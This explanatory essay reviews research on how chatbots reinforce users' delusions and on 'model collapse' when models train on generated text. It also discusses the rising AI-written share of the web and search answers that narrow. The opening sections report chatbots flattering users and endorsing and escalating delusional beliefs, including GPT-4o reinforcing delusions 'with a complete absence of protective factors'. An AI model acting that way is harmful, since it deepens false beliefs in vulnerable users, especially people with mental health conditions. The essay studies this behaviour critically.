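Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the same 19 people's messages in *The Dynamics of Delusion* to test whether the chatbots influenced the users or merely echoed them. They built a statistical model in which every delusional message makes later delusional messages more likely, by an amount that fades with each turn. When they removed the chatbot's influence on the user, the model fitted the logs far worse, as one would expect if the chatbots and users influenced each other.

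A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect halved in less than half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted nearly twice as long, and on average it raised the odds of a delusional reply by almost 50%. The largest influence overall was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. On average, this roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion.

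If this is right, sycophancy toward the user is only part of the mechanism. Chandra and colleagues' bot responds to whatever the user has just said and keeps no record of its own claims. A real chatbot's prompt includes the conversation so far, so a delusional answer becomes part of the text it continues. Developers who test only whether a chatbot gives a bad answer would miss this effect. Mehta and colleagues recommend also testing whether it can recover after giving one.

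The method has limits, most of which Mehta and colleagues acknowledge. They show that chatbot messages help predict what the user writes next, but a third factor could produce the same pattern. If user and chatbot spend an hour on the same strange theory, for instance, the subject will make delusional messages cluster together. The labels may also exaggerate the links between messages. The language model that labeled each message was also given the three messages before it, so a chatbot's delusional claim may have made the model more likely to label the user's next message delusional.

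### Cause or company

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) proposed the two-way account in *Technological folie à deux* before anyone had tested it on logs. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. In their account, the chatbot tends to agree with the user and can adapt to her, while she prefers evidence that fits what she already believes and readily treats the chatbot as a person. Her messages shape its replies, which strengthen the beliefs behind her next messages. The result is an "echo chamber of one", in which she loses the corrections that other people would normally supply.

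Dohnány and colleagues think people with mental health conditions face the greatest risk, because they may update their beliefs differently, find it harder to test them against reality, and be more isolated. Two of the researchers had seen similar patterns in their own patients at British clinics. The group doesn't expect the problem to disappear as models improve, since companies are making chatbots more personal and giving them longer memories, which makes them adapt more to their users.

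The philosopher Lucy Osler describes such false beliefs as built jointly by a person and an AI. She considers the usual picture, in which a chatbot passes a falsehood to a user, too simple. A user may supply the suspicion while the chatbot supplies the names, the reasons and the story that connects them, and then it may be unclear whose delusion it was.

The main alternative is that chatbots accompany delusions without causing them. Psychiatrists have long known that delusions incorporate the technology of their day. A 1919 paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, and later patients had delusions about radio and television. Technology gave these delusions their content, but the patients would presumably have had other delusions without it. On this view, someone who becomes convinced that a chatbot is sentient might otherwise have become convinced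 of something else, and the chat logs would record an illness that was developing anyway.

In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin grants that the themes of these delusions are old, but he thinks chatbots differ from earlier technology because they reply, show signs of empathy and reinforce the belief, whereas a radio never replied to the person who believed it was listening. This is a good reason to suspect that chatbots reinforce delusions more than earlier machines did, but it doesn't show how much more. The effect of agreement also has to be compared with that of some other response. Contradicting a patient's delusion often fails too, as Mehta and colleagues point out, so a chatbot that argued back would not necessarily have prevented anything.

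Chandra and colleagues' model also does not explain delusions as psychiatrists define them. The standard American diagnostic manual defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence." The simulated user never holds such a belief. Even at 99% confidence, she would change her mind if enough contrary evidence reached her, and she stays wrong only because it doesn't. The model can explain how a healthy person becomes very sure of something false, but not why some people stay sure after their families have shown them the evidence.

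An experiment to separate the two accounts would have to try to induce delusions in people, which no ethics board would allow. A rough substitute is to check whether there are fewer new cases when people move to a less agreeable model, as there should be if chatbots contribute to delusions. Moore and colleagues couldn't tell whether GPT-5 differed from the older GPT-4o because they had too few conversations with GPT-5 (11.8% of the total, against 81% for GPT-4o). They did find that sycophancy and delusional messages continued with GPT-5.

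Notes from the research assistants who tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 for *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) suggest some improvement from the first model to the second. One described a conversation with GPT-4o as full of delusion and escalation, "with a complete absence of protective factors." Another noted that GPT-5 had calmed the user's more delusional impulses and avoided claiming to be conscious. In a different conversation, however, GPT-5 redirected the user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence.

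## What happens to a model trained on generated text

In every conversation described so far, the chatbot's parameters stayed the same. The loop also has a slower path, through training. The worry about it goes back to Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, who described it in a 2023 preprint, *The Curse of Recursion*, and then in a 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*.

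Their experiments, and most of those that followed, involve no people. A model generates text, a second model trains on that text and generates more, and so on. Each round is one generation. In the purest version, known as replacement, generated text takes the place of all human text. Developers usually keep human text in their training data, so these experiments are closer to a stress test than a forecast.

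### Early collapse, late collapse and three errors

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages of collapse. In early collapse, a model starts to lose the rare parts of the original text, such as unusual facts, words and opinions. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original text and is often far less varied. Early collapse is easy to miss because it hardly affects scores on tests made up mostly of common material.

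They attribute the decline to three kinds of error that build up over the generations. The main one arises because each model generates a finite amount of text, which can leave out rare items by chance. This error would disappear if each generation trained on an unlimited amount of text.

Another error arises when a model is too simple for its source. Suppose a program has to describe the heights of a crowd of adults and toddlers with a single bell curve. However many people the program measures, the curve will peak between the two groups, at a height that hardly anyone in the crowd has. On its own, this error occurs only once, because a second program can copy the first one's bell curve exactly.

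The remaining error comes from imperfect training. The algorithm that adjusts the parameters may favor some patterns over others, or the training objective may not quite match what the developers want. Neither unlimited text nor a more flexible model would remove this error. A more flexible model can even add error, because it can reproduce chance patterns in its training sample more closely.

### How a rare item vanishes

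The effect of finite samples is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose one in every hundred sentences about Orrin Bay mentions the old cannery. A model learns this proportion perfectly and generates 100 sentences. Each one has a 99% chance of leaving out the cannery, so the chance that they all do is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

If the generated text never mentions the cannery, the next model trained on it gives the cannery a probability of zero. Later models can't recover it without new human text.

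If the cannery survives, it may turn up once, twice or five times, and the next model will learn that frequency as its true share. The share stays at 1% on average, but it can recover from any value except zero. Shumailov and colleagues show that this kind of resampling always ends with a single item making up all of the text. An item's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, so the cannery has a 1% chance of making up all of the text and a 99% chance of disappearing.

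Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long this takes. Suppose an item occurs c times in the original text and makes up only a small share of it. The chance that the item has disappeared after a given number of generations is then roughly

e^(−c × g)

where g is 1 for the first generation, and each further generation replaces g with 1 − e^(−g). The formula gives these figures:

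| Occurrences in the original text | Gone after 1 generation | Gone after 10 | Gone after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | less than 0.1% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | less than 0.1% | less than 0.1% | 14% |

Suresh and colleagues conclude, fairly reassuringly, that common words and phrases could last for a very large number of generations. Facts that appear only once in the training text, as the opening date of a small-town footbridge might, are less safe. They are the first to vanish, and Kalai and colleagues expect base models to make mistakes on them.

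Unlike a list of frequencies, a language model generalizes from similar sentences. It can therefore give some probability to a sentence it has never seen, so a lost item can sometimes come back. But what comes back may be false, like the wrong year for the footbridge.

### How a bell curve narrows

Variety can also shrink without any particular item disappearing. Suppose a program draws 100 numbers from a bell curve, fits a new bell curve to them, draws 100 numbers from the new curve, and repeats this many times. It fits each curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the sample most probable. To estimate the variance, a measure of how widely the numbers spread, it averages their squared distances from the sample's own mean. That mean lies closer to the sampled numbers than the true mean does, so the estimate is slightly low. On average, a generation keeps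 99/100 of the variance it started with. After 100 generations the average is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37% of the original variance.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the shortfall and keeps the average variance constant. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that even then, the variance in any one chain of generations eventually shrinks to zero. This happens because successive changes compound. A variance that rises by 10% and then falls by 10% ends up at 99% of its starting value. By a rough calculation, a typical chain has about 36% of its variance left after 100 corrected generations, compared with about 13% without the correction. The average stays at 100% because the variance has grown in a few of the corrected chains. According to *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It*, no other method of estimation can do fundamentally better.

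The curve's mean also drifts at random and settles at a different value in each chain. A chain can end up producing almost the same number every time, and that number can be far from the original mean.

This happens slowly when the samples are large. Suresh and colleagues found that the spread takes roughly as many generations to vanish as there are numbers in each sample, so with a million numbers it would take about a million generations. The language models in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment deteriorated within ten generations. Chance omissions from a large sample can hardly explain that. The remaining explanations are the other two errors and the way the models' output was selected.

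### From church towers to jackrabbits

The experiment used OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Shumailov and colleagues first fine-tuned it (trained it further) on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into passages of 64 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and had the model continue each passage for another 64 tokens. The continuations formed a new dataset the same size as the original, which the researchers used to train the next model. They repeated this process up to generation 9 and ran the whole experiment five times.

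They measured the results by perplexity, which is based on the probabilities a model gives to the tokens that actually come next in a text. A perplexity of 34 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. On real Wikipedia text, OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on real articles. Later generations that trained only on generated text did 20 to 28 points worse. That is a substantial loss, but they still predicted Wikipedia much better than OPT-125m did before fine-tuning.

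In a second version, each new generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, and performance declined only slightly. The models in this version went through their training data ten times instead of five, so the original articles may not account for the whole difference. Even so, the result suggests that a small amount of human text helps a lot.

Shumailov and colleagues also used the first model, which was fine-tuned on real Wikipedia articles, to score the text that later models wrote. The first model gave a high probability to more and more of this text, as one would expect if the later models were losing the tails, the rare material in the articles. But the later models also wrote a growing amount of strange text that the first model would almost never have produced.

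One example began with a passage about medieval church towers. Generation 0 continued it with more about architecture, and generation 1 wrote about a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. Generation 5 listed languages, from English to Kyrgyz. Generation 9 wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The example makes generation 0 look better than it was. That model had trained on real articles, but it had already described a church as both 18th-century and dating from the late 19th century.

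A simpler possible explanation for the jackrabbits is that small models tend to repeat themselves and the later ones learned to do the same. To test this, Shumailov and colleagues penalized repetition while the models generated text. Perplexity doubled from the original experiment, and the models were at least as prone to collapse, so repetition wasn't the cause.

The experiment provides little evidence about large models trained from scratch. Shumailov and colleagues write that they could easily repeat their experiments with larger models and without fine-tuning, but chose not to because of the carbon emissions. They also point out that their proofs concern an endless series of generations, and that complete collapse may or may not occur within a few.

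### Selecting the most probable output

Shumailov and colleagues generated their text with beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step and outputs the highest-scoring one at the end. Beam search therefore skips improbable continuations that random sampling would sometimes choose. This may be one reason the models deteriorated so much faster than the bell curve would suggest.

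Experiments with images show how much selection matters. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained image generators from scratch on faces and handwritten digits. Each generation after the first learned only from images made by earlier ones. ("MAD" stands for "Model Autophagy Disorder", by analogy with mad cow disease.) When they chose the images at random, quality and diversity both fell. A cross-hatched pattern spread over the faces, and by the tenth generation the digits were illegible.

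They then set the generators to favor typical images, as developers often do to get better-looking pictures. The digits stayed realistic, but their diversity fell faster, until the generator produced little more than one version of each digit.

Their mathematical model uses a bell curve again, but each generation draws its numbers from a curve narrower than the one it fitted. If the narrower curve has 80% of the fitted variance, about 11% of the original variance remains after ten generations (0.8¹⁰), and larger samples don't prevent this loss. Most chatbots also select their output to some degree, because developers commonly adjust the sampling to make improbable tokens rarer than the model's own probabilities would imply.

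### Fewer phrases and sentence structures

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) measured the loss of variety in language directly in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*. They trained six generations of a somewhat larger version of OPT, with 350 million parameters, to summarize news, complete scientific abstracts or write stories. One of their measures is the share of a text's three-word sequences that are distinct, which is low when the text is full of stock phrases.

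| Task | Human text | First model | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 81.1% | 68.5% | 49.2% |
| Scientific abstracts | 75.0% | 48.3% | 29.5% |
| Stories | 70.6% | 44.2% | 38.6% |

The first model in each row trained on human text, so generated training data did not cause the drop from the first column to the second. For stories, that drop was 26 points, while the next five generations together lost fewer than 6. A single model's output can therefore be much less varied than human writing before any collapse begins. For news summaries, most of the loss came after that first drop.

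Sentence structure also became more uniform. On Guo and colleagues' measure of grammatical variety across sentences, the score for stories fell from 4.23 with the first model to 1.96 with the sixth. Variety of meaning hardly changed, but successive sentences became less and less related. In the scientific abstracts, later models added link after link to code and data that supposedly accompanied the paper. This exaggerated a common feature of real abstracts in the field, which often end with one such link.

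### More correct and less varied

A model can lose variety while becoming more accurate. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, showed this with logical expressions such as "not (True and False)", whose truth a computer can check. They trained a small language model from scratch on 10,000 expressions that were all true, had it generate 10,000 more, and trained a new model on those. They repeated this for 50 generations.

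About a fifth of the first model's expressions were false, but by generation 6 all the expressions were true. Meanwhile, variety fell steeply, as measured by the number of changes needed to turn one expression into another. The number of different expressions stayed about the same for the first ten generations, then dropped to about 400 by generation 15 and fewer than ten by generation 21. From generation 39, the models wrote only one expression, which was correct.

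The process amplified whichever kind of expression was in the majority, rather than favoring true ones. When Briesch and colleagues started with only false expressions, the output became about a fifth true and then entirely false again. When they started with an even mixture, one of five runs quickly became all true, another quickly became all false, a third drifted toward true, and two stayed balanced. Glickman and Sharot's network similarly exaggerated its trainers' slight tendency to see sad faces.

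The sampling settings probably explain part of this. Briesch and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8, which raises the odds between any two of a model's options to the power of 1.25, making the likelier one likelier still. Suppose 70% of the pages about Orrin Bay's bridge date it to 1931, which is correct, and 30% to 1913. A model that had learned these shares exactly would write 1931 about 74% of the time at that temperature. If each new model learned from the last one's output, the share would be about 93% after five generations and more than 99.9% after ten. If the original shares had been reversed, the wrong date would have taken over in the same way.

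Losing the tails can remove rare errors as well as rare facts, so the resulting model may score better on a test while containing less information. If the woman's page is the only one with the wrong date, this kind of training would probably remove both her mistake and the information about the cannery.

### Fluent and wrong

Accuracy can also fall while the writing still looks normal. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained Google's Gemma 3 1B, a model with about one billion parameters, on Wikipedia text of which 25%, 50% or 100% was generated. (Other researchers use "knowledge collapse" to mean a shrinking of what a community of people knows.) The team tested each generation of the model on 100 questions in each of five subjects, including geography and world religions.

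The paper describes three stages. At first the model answers as well as before. Then it gives more wrong answers, but still in the right format and with high confidence. Finally it stops following instructions, and its accuracy falls close to chance. The second stage began within a few generations when all the training text was generated, around the middle of the experiment when half was, and only late when a quarter was. The timing of the last stage also depended on the prompt. The model broke down by generation 6 when the prompt included worked examples, but stayed above chance until about generation 8 when asked for a short answer.

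One question asked what two groups in ancient India had jointly opposed. When half of the training text was generated, the generation 1 model gave the right answer, "Brahminic orthodoxy", with 95% probability. Generation 6 gave a wrong answer, "Legalistic asceticism", with 90% probability, which rose to 98% by generation 11. When all of the training text was generated, the same wrong answer appeared in generation 2, and the model wrote gibberish by generation 11.

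This example doesn't show the model losing a fact it had reliably known, because the model had also been wrong before any of this training, with a probability of 77%. The averages over many questions are better evidence, but they come from one small model that got at most about half of the answers right to begin with.

Medical text is a more worrying case. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained a model to write reports on 9,781 chest X-rays. The X-rays were real in every generation, but every model after the first learned from generated reports. After four rounds, the model's vocabulary had shrunk from 8,186 words to 94. The rate at which it reported no acute findings when the patient had a serious condition rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

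The rate of made-up findings stayed at about 20%, and most of the added danger came from conditions the model no longer mentioned. A count of hallucinations would therefore have missed the decline. The exact percentages may be unreliable, because the paper contradicts itself in places. It reports that the last model classified 95% of the images as normal, and also that the same model found a collapsed lung in 95% of them.

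### Measures that miss the loss

Some common measures improve as a model deteriorates. In Guo and colleagues' story task, perplexity fell from 14.1 to 2.7 over six generations, and lower perplexity is normally better. They used it to check how well each model fitted its training data, and generated text is easier to predict because it is less varied. When He and colleagues tested models on real clinical notes, perplexity rose from 17 to 787 over four generations, even as the models became more confident about generated text.

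Counting the different words a model uses can also be misleading. He and colleagues repeated their experiment on notes about glaucoma patients with Qwen3-8B, a newer model with eight billion parameters. Its vocabulary grew from 11,195 different words to 37,456, but most of the additions were irrelevant to medicine, and the terms that distinguish one type of glaucoma from another became 78.5% less frequent.

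Researchers haven't agreed on how to choose among these measures. Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues write in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs* that the evidence on the severity of collapse in language models is fragmented, partly because each study measures it differently. A rise of 20 points in perplexity, a fall of 19 points in distinct phrases and a tripling of missed diagnoses can't be placed on one scale. None of them measures how likely a particular fact, such as the year a footbridge opened, is to survive.

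## Whether model collapse threatens the models in use

The models that ended up writing about jackrabbits were each trained only on the previous model's text. Commercial developers, by contrast, keep the human text they have already collected, discard much of what they gather from the web, and check some kinds of generated text before training on it, and each of these practices changes the outcome.

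### Adding generated text instead of substituting it

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacement with accumulation, in which each model's output is added to the original data and all earlier output.

They began with experiments, then explained the results with a regression. In a version with houses, a program learns to predict prices from d features, such as floor area and age, using T real sales. Real prices scatter around the true relationship with variance σ². The program estimates a weight for each feature and makes up new prices for the same houses, adding fresh scatter of the same size to its predictions. The next program learns from those prices. Under replacement, the average squared error of the program in generation g is

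σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1) × g

so it grows without limit. Under accumulation it is

σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/g²)

and the sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Every batch of made-up prices brings in new random error. But the tenth batch is only a tenth of the data when it arrives, so it shifts the weights a tenth as far, and its contribution to the squared error is a hundredth as large.

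The table gives the error as a multiple of the first program's.

| Generation | Replacement | Replacement, with a larger generated set each time | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Keeping the original data limits the error, even though it makes up only 1% of the total by generation 100. The growth of the dataset doesn't explain the benefit by itself, because in the middle case, where each program learns from a larger set of purely generated prices, the error grows slowly but still has no limit.

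Experiments with text gave the same result. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of stories at a kindergarten reading level. Under replacement, every model got worse at predicting the original stories, and by the eighth generation the largest was writing nonexistent words such as "possibilitant". Under accumulation, the models predicted the original stories as well as before or better.

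Images of faces were a partial exception. Error still rose under accumulation, though much more slowly. The generated faces kept broad differences such as sex but lost glasses and other accessories. So accumulation can prevent a general breakdown while some of the tails of the distribution still disappear.

The stories are also a poor test of whether the tails survive, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" data in a small vocabulary and with hardly any obscure facts to lose. Accumulation does guarantee that a sentence about Orrin Bay's cannery stays in the training data, but it can become rarer. If one sentence in a hundred mentions the cannery and the next model's hundred sentences all leave it out, the share falls to one in two hundred. A later model could still learn about the cannery, but would be less likely to.

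### When a small generated share still does harm

Scaling laws describe how a model's error falls as its training data and size grow, and developers use them to help decide how much data and computing power to buy. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) treats collapse as a change in these laws. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), a later paper by several of the same researchers, argues that mixing in human data doesn't solve the problem.

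It also uses regression, but with a single round of training on a mixture. If N is the total number of examples, p the share that is generated, and c² a measure of how far the generator's answers are from the truth, the error is roughly

σ²d ÷ N + p²c²

More data shrinks only the first term, so the error levels off near p²c² unless the generated share goes to zero. Giving generated examples a lower weight doesn't remove this limit unless the weight is zero.

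According to the paper's abstract, collapse can occur when as little as 1% of the data is generated. This is correct in the sense that a limit exists, but the limit is very low because the share is squared. With 1% generated data, it is 0.0001c², a hundredth of the limit at 10%. If σ² and c² are both 1, the second term matches the first, the ordinary error, only when there are 10,000 examples for every feature. A developer with less data would mostly notice the ordinary error.

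Dohmatob and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, again using simple stories that a larger model had written. Adding moderate amounts of GPT-2's own stories to the training data slowed the improvement that came with more data. The researchers expected the improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment didn't reach that point. In a separate test using only generated stories, larger versions of the model did better than smaller ones when trained on fewer than about 10 billion tokens, and worse when trained on more than about 30 billion.

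The two regressions are compatible. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' formula, the model in generation 100 has a hundred times as much data as the first, and its error is 1.63 times the first model's. If all that data had been real sales, the error would have fallen to about a hundredth of the first model's. Accumulating data therefore keeps a model from getting much worse, but the generated data do not improve it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe this as avoiding collapse, although it would count as collapse in Dohmatob and colleagues' use of the word.

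The real-world value of c² is unknown and isn't fixed. The formula assumes that the generator's mistakes stay the same size however much text it produces, but companies keep replacing their generators with better ones. Dohmatob and colleagues also define synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from that of the test data, so a human-written page full of mistakes does the same kind of harm.

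*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyzes a network in which many models learn from one another. A model that learns only from generated text can avoid collapse if the model that wrote the text had learned from stable sources. It collapses if any model it learns from, directly or through other models, had no such source. This fits the accumulation result, in which the original data keep each generation from drifting. The danger therefore depends on the sources behind the generated text as well as its percentage of the training set. A page that a chatbot wrote from the town archive does not pose the same risk as one it wrote from another chatbot's page.

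### Eight meanings of one word

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions. Three define collapse as a rise in average error on real data, either a severe rise, any rise, or a rise without limit. Four define it by changes in what the model produces: its variety shrinks toward nothing, whole groups in the data vanish or blur together, rare items disappear, or content appears that the original data never contained. The eighth is the change in scaling laws.

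Because of these differences, researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph. In an experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same curve as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

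A single paper can also shift between meanings of "model collapse". Shumailov and colleagues' chain of bell curves loses its variance, and its distance from the original curve grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the distance grows because the mean drifts, not because the variance is lost.

Their reading of the church-tower experiment is less convincing. They say it shows no loss of the tails, partly because later models produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability. But we would expect that shift if improbable text were disappearing.

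Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that models trained on accumulating data will not fail catastrophically, but they expect some rare material to be lost and don't know how much or how fast. They support the forecast of no catastrophic failure with the resampling model in which one item eventually takes over. According to that model, developers with a quadrillion tokens of text could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse. But the calculation assumes each model learns its data perfectly, and rare items disappear long before total collapse.

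Two of the four researchers, Schaeffer and Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation paper, so this is not an outside review of the dispute. They acknowledge that the main gap in their case is that the proofs about accumulation cover only average error. To their knowledge, nobody had connected the other meanings of collapse to how data build up over time.

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of collapse since then. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proposes defining it by what happens in a single chain of models, because no developer trains hundreds of chains and averages them. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) still found no general definition at the end of that year.

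### What a checker can repair

Developers can also select which generated text to train on. In an invented example, 70% of a model's answers correctly date the Orrin Bay footbridge to 1931, and 30% date it to 1913. A checker lets through 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. This triples the odds on 1931 from 7:3 to 7:1, so a new model that learns these shares exactly gives the right year 87.5% of the time. A second round raises this to about 95%. Training on generated text improves the model here because the checker adds information that the model lacked.

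A biased checker adds misinformation in the same way. If it favors 1913 by the same margin, the right answer's share falls to 44% after one round and 21% after two. A checker that can't tell the years apart leaves the shares unchanged, however many answers it rejects.

People also check answers when they decide what to publish, but they may not do it well. If they accepted right and wrong answers about the footbridge at the rates in Shaw and Nave's laboratory study, the share of right answers would rise from 70% to only 73%. However, the participants in that study were solving puzzles, and people may take more care with a web page they are publishing.

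*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) works this out for regression. The verifier has its own estimate of the true relationship and keeps only the generated examples that fall near its predictions. Part of the retrained model's error comes from chance and shrinks as examples are added. The rest depends on how far the verifier's estimate is from the truth, and more generated data can't remove it.

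Mathematics and code suit this method because the check can be largely independent of the model. A computer can run a generated program against tests or verify each step of a formal proof, and it will reject a false step however fluent the explanation. Tests can miss bugs, but they don't share the model's errors. No program can check a paragraph of local history this way. A developer could ask human raters or another model to judge it, but raters often favor answers that agree with them, and the other model may have learned the same wrong date from the same page.

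Even a perfect check for truth would not preserve variety in the training data. Briesch and colleagues' models ended up repeating a single correct expression, and a checker would have passed every copy. To preserve variety, a developer would need to check what the data as a whole leaves out, as well as whether each sentence is true.

### How much of the web is generated

The best estimate of the total comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers use for training text. In August 2026, about 24% of pages with enough text to test contained AI-generated or AI-edited writing. The share was close to zero before 2022, and since January 2025 it has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year.

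That figure covers all the pages in the archive, and the share is higher among newly published articles. Graphite's *AI Search Collapse* reports that about as many new articles are now AI-generated as human-written. According to Visokay and colleagues, Graphite's figures for new English-language articles stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. The overall AI share can keep rising while the share among new articles holds steady, because new pages join a mostly human-written archive. This doesn't explain why the overall rise has sped up.

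All these numbers depend on software that uses style to estimate whether a model wrote a text. The main detector that Visokay and colleagues used identified 72% of fully generated English text in one benchmark, but only 36% of generated text in other languages. Among pages from before 2022, when models wrote very little web text, it still flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. A raw count would therefore have put the AI share of bilingual pages above a quarter even if the true share were zero.

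Visokay and colleagues used the old pages to estimate the false alarms and labeled texts to estimate the misses, then corrected for both. The correction is more reliable for English, because the labeled texts in other languages came from models of around 2023 and covered only some of the languages on the web. Their statistical range of 22.9% to 24.4% seems too narrow, since it doesn't account for errors in the benchmarks.

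Graphite ran a simpler test of an earlier detector. The detector misclassified 4.2% of human articles and 0.6% of AI ones, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Graphite had generated the AI articles with GPT-4o, so the 0.6% rate may not hold for other models or for text that a person has revised.

A detector doesn't measure a page's accuracy. The 24% includes pages by knowledgeable people who used AI to tidy their sentences, and these may be as good as any other source. If the woman in Orrin Bay copied 1913 from a chatbot into a page she wrote herself, a detector would probably classify the page as human-written.

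Developers filter what they collect, so 24% isn't the share in any company's training set either. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading developers already hold large collections of human text, and Common Crawl's older scans are also still available. These archives meet the main condition for accumulation, but developers still depend on the recent web for facts about anything that happened later.

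Where generated text appears may matter more than how common it is on average. In August 2026 it appeared on 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local groups, compared with 11.6% on the most connected sites and about 6% on .gov and .edu sites. Facts about a small town's footbridge are likely to be on the least connected sites, and if those sites get them wrong, few other pages are likely to have the correct information.

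### Search answers built on earlier answers

Retrieval is faster than training and gives each page more weight, because an assistant may compose its answer from only ten sources.

Graphite simulated what happens when some of those sources were written by the assistant itself. It took pages that ChatGPT or Google had cited for a question and had a model use them to answer the question ten times. The model then rewrote one of its answers as an online article. In one version, the article replaced an original source, and the process repeated for up to 20 rounds. A harsher version replaced every source at once. The most realistic version added the new articles to a pool, and a search tool chose the most relevant passages from it.

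One question asked for the best streamers on Twitch, a video site. At first the ten answers named different people. After five rounds of replacing one source at a time, every streamer appeared in all ten answers or in none, and one who had originally appeared in five was now in all ten. Across 1,019 questions and 1,528 runs, 79.6% of the runs ended with essentially the same answer every time. Graphite calls this "AI search collapse". The models cited their own articles disproportionately often, even after Graphite allowed for source quality. Answers didn't converge in a control without such articles.

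The simulation leaves out some factors that would slow the process. No person published anything new while it ran, and in two versions the original sources were certain to disappear. Each article also answered exactly the question the model would face next. The 79.6% is the share of runs that collapsed under these conditions, so it isn't a forecast for real search assistants.

Graphite also left out factual questions, because agreement on a correct answer isn't a problem. Its results are about recommendations and advice, so they don't show that a false date would spread, although a model that favors its own articles would presumably favor the errors in them too.

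Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* notes that Graphite advises companies on becoming more visible in AI search, so it has a stake in the subject. Axios adds that the simulation doesn't prove real search assistants are collapsing. OpenAI told Axios that it was constantly refining its search index and ranking, and Anthropic said that it was always improving its methods.

Graphite has collected some evidence of how often real assistants retrieve AI-generated pages. It ran a detector on the pages ChatGPT cited when answering a set of questions, and classed 38.9% of them as wholly or partly AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Most of the questions asked for comparisons of products, places or people, which attract commercial writing. For the more general questions, the June figure was 27.5%. These results can't be compared with Graphite's earlier count, reported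 by Axios in 2025, which found that 14% of articles ranking in Google Search were AI-generated, because that count used a different detector and a stricter standard.

A search tool can also return a higher share of model-written pages than the collection it searches contains. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026), by researchers at the search engine company Naver, reports an experiment in which models had written 67% of the available pages but more than 80% of the pages retrieved. This effect comes from how the tool ranks pages, so a developer can counter it by changing the ranking, without training a new model. For the same reason, good results from a newly trained model are weak evidence that its search answers aren't narrowing.

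### The record of the newest models

If generated text were already ruining new models, they should be getting worse at predicting text, as models did in the replacement experiments. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the logarithm of each of its base models' perplexity on text set aside from training (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. If these are natural logarithms, the models' uncertainty about the next token fell from the equivalent of choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens to 2.1.

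*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes the figures for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Across 13 models, the logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), a commentary by an outside researcher, takes the figures as confirmation that pretraining still improves models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports a falling curve for Anthropic's models too.

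This is strong evidence against a general decline. Over the same period, the AI-generated share of the web rose from almost nothing to nearly a quarter, and the leading models improved faster at the end than at the beginning. Developers more than made up for any harm the generated text did.

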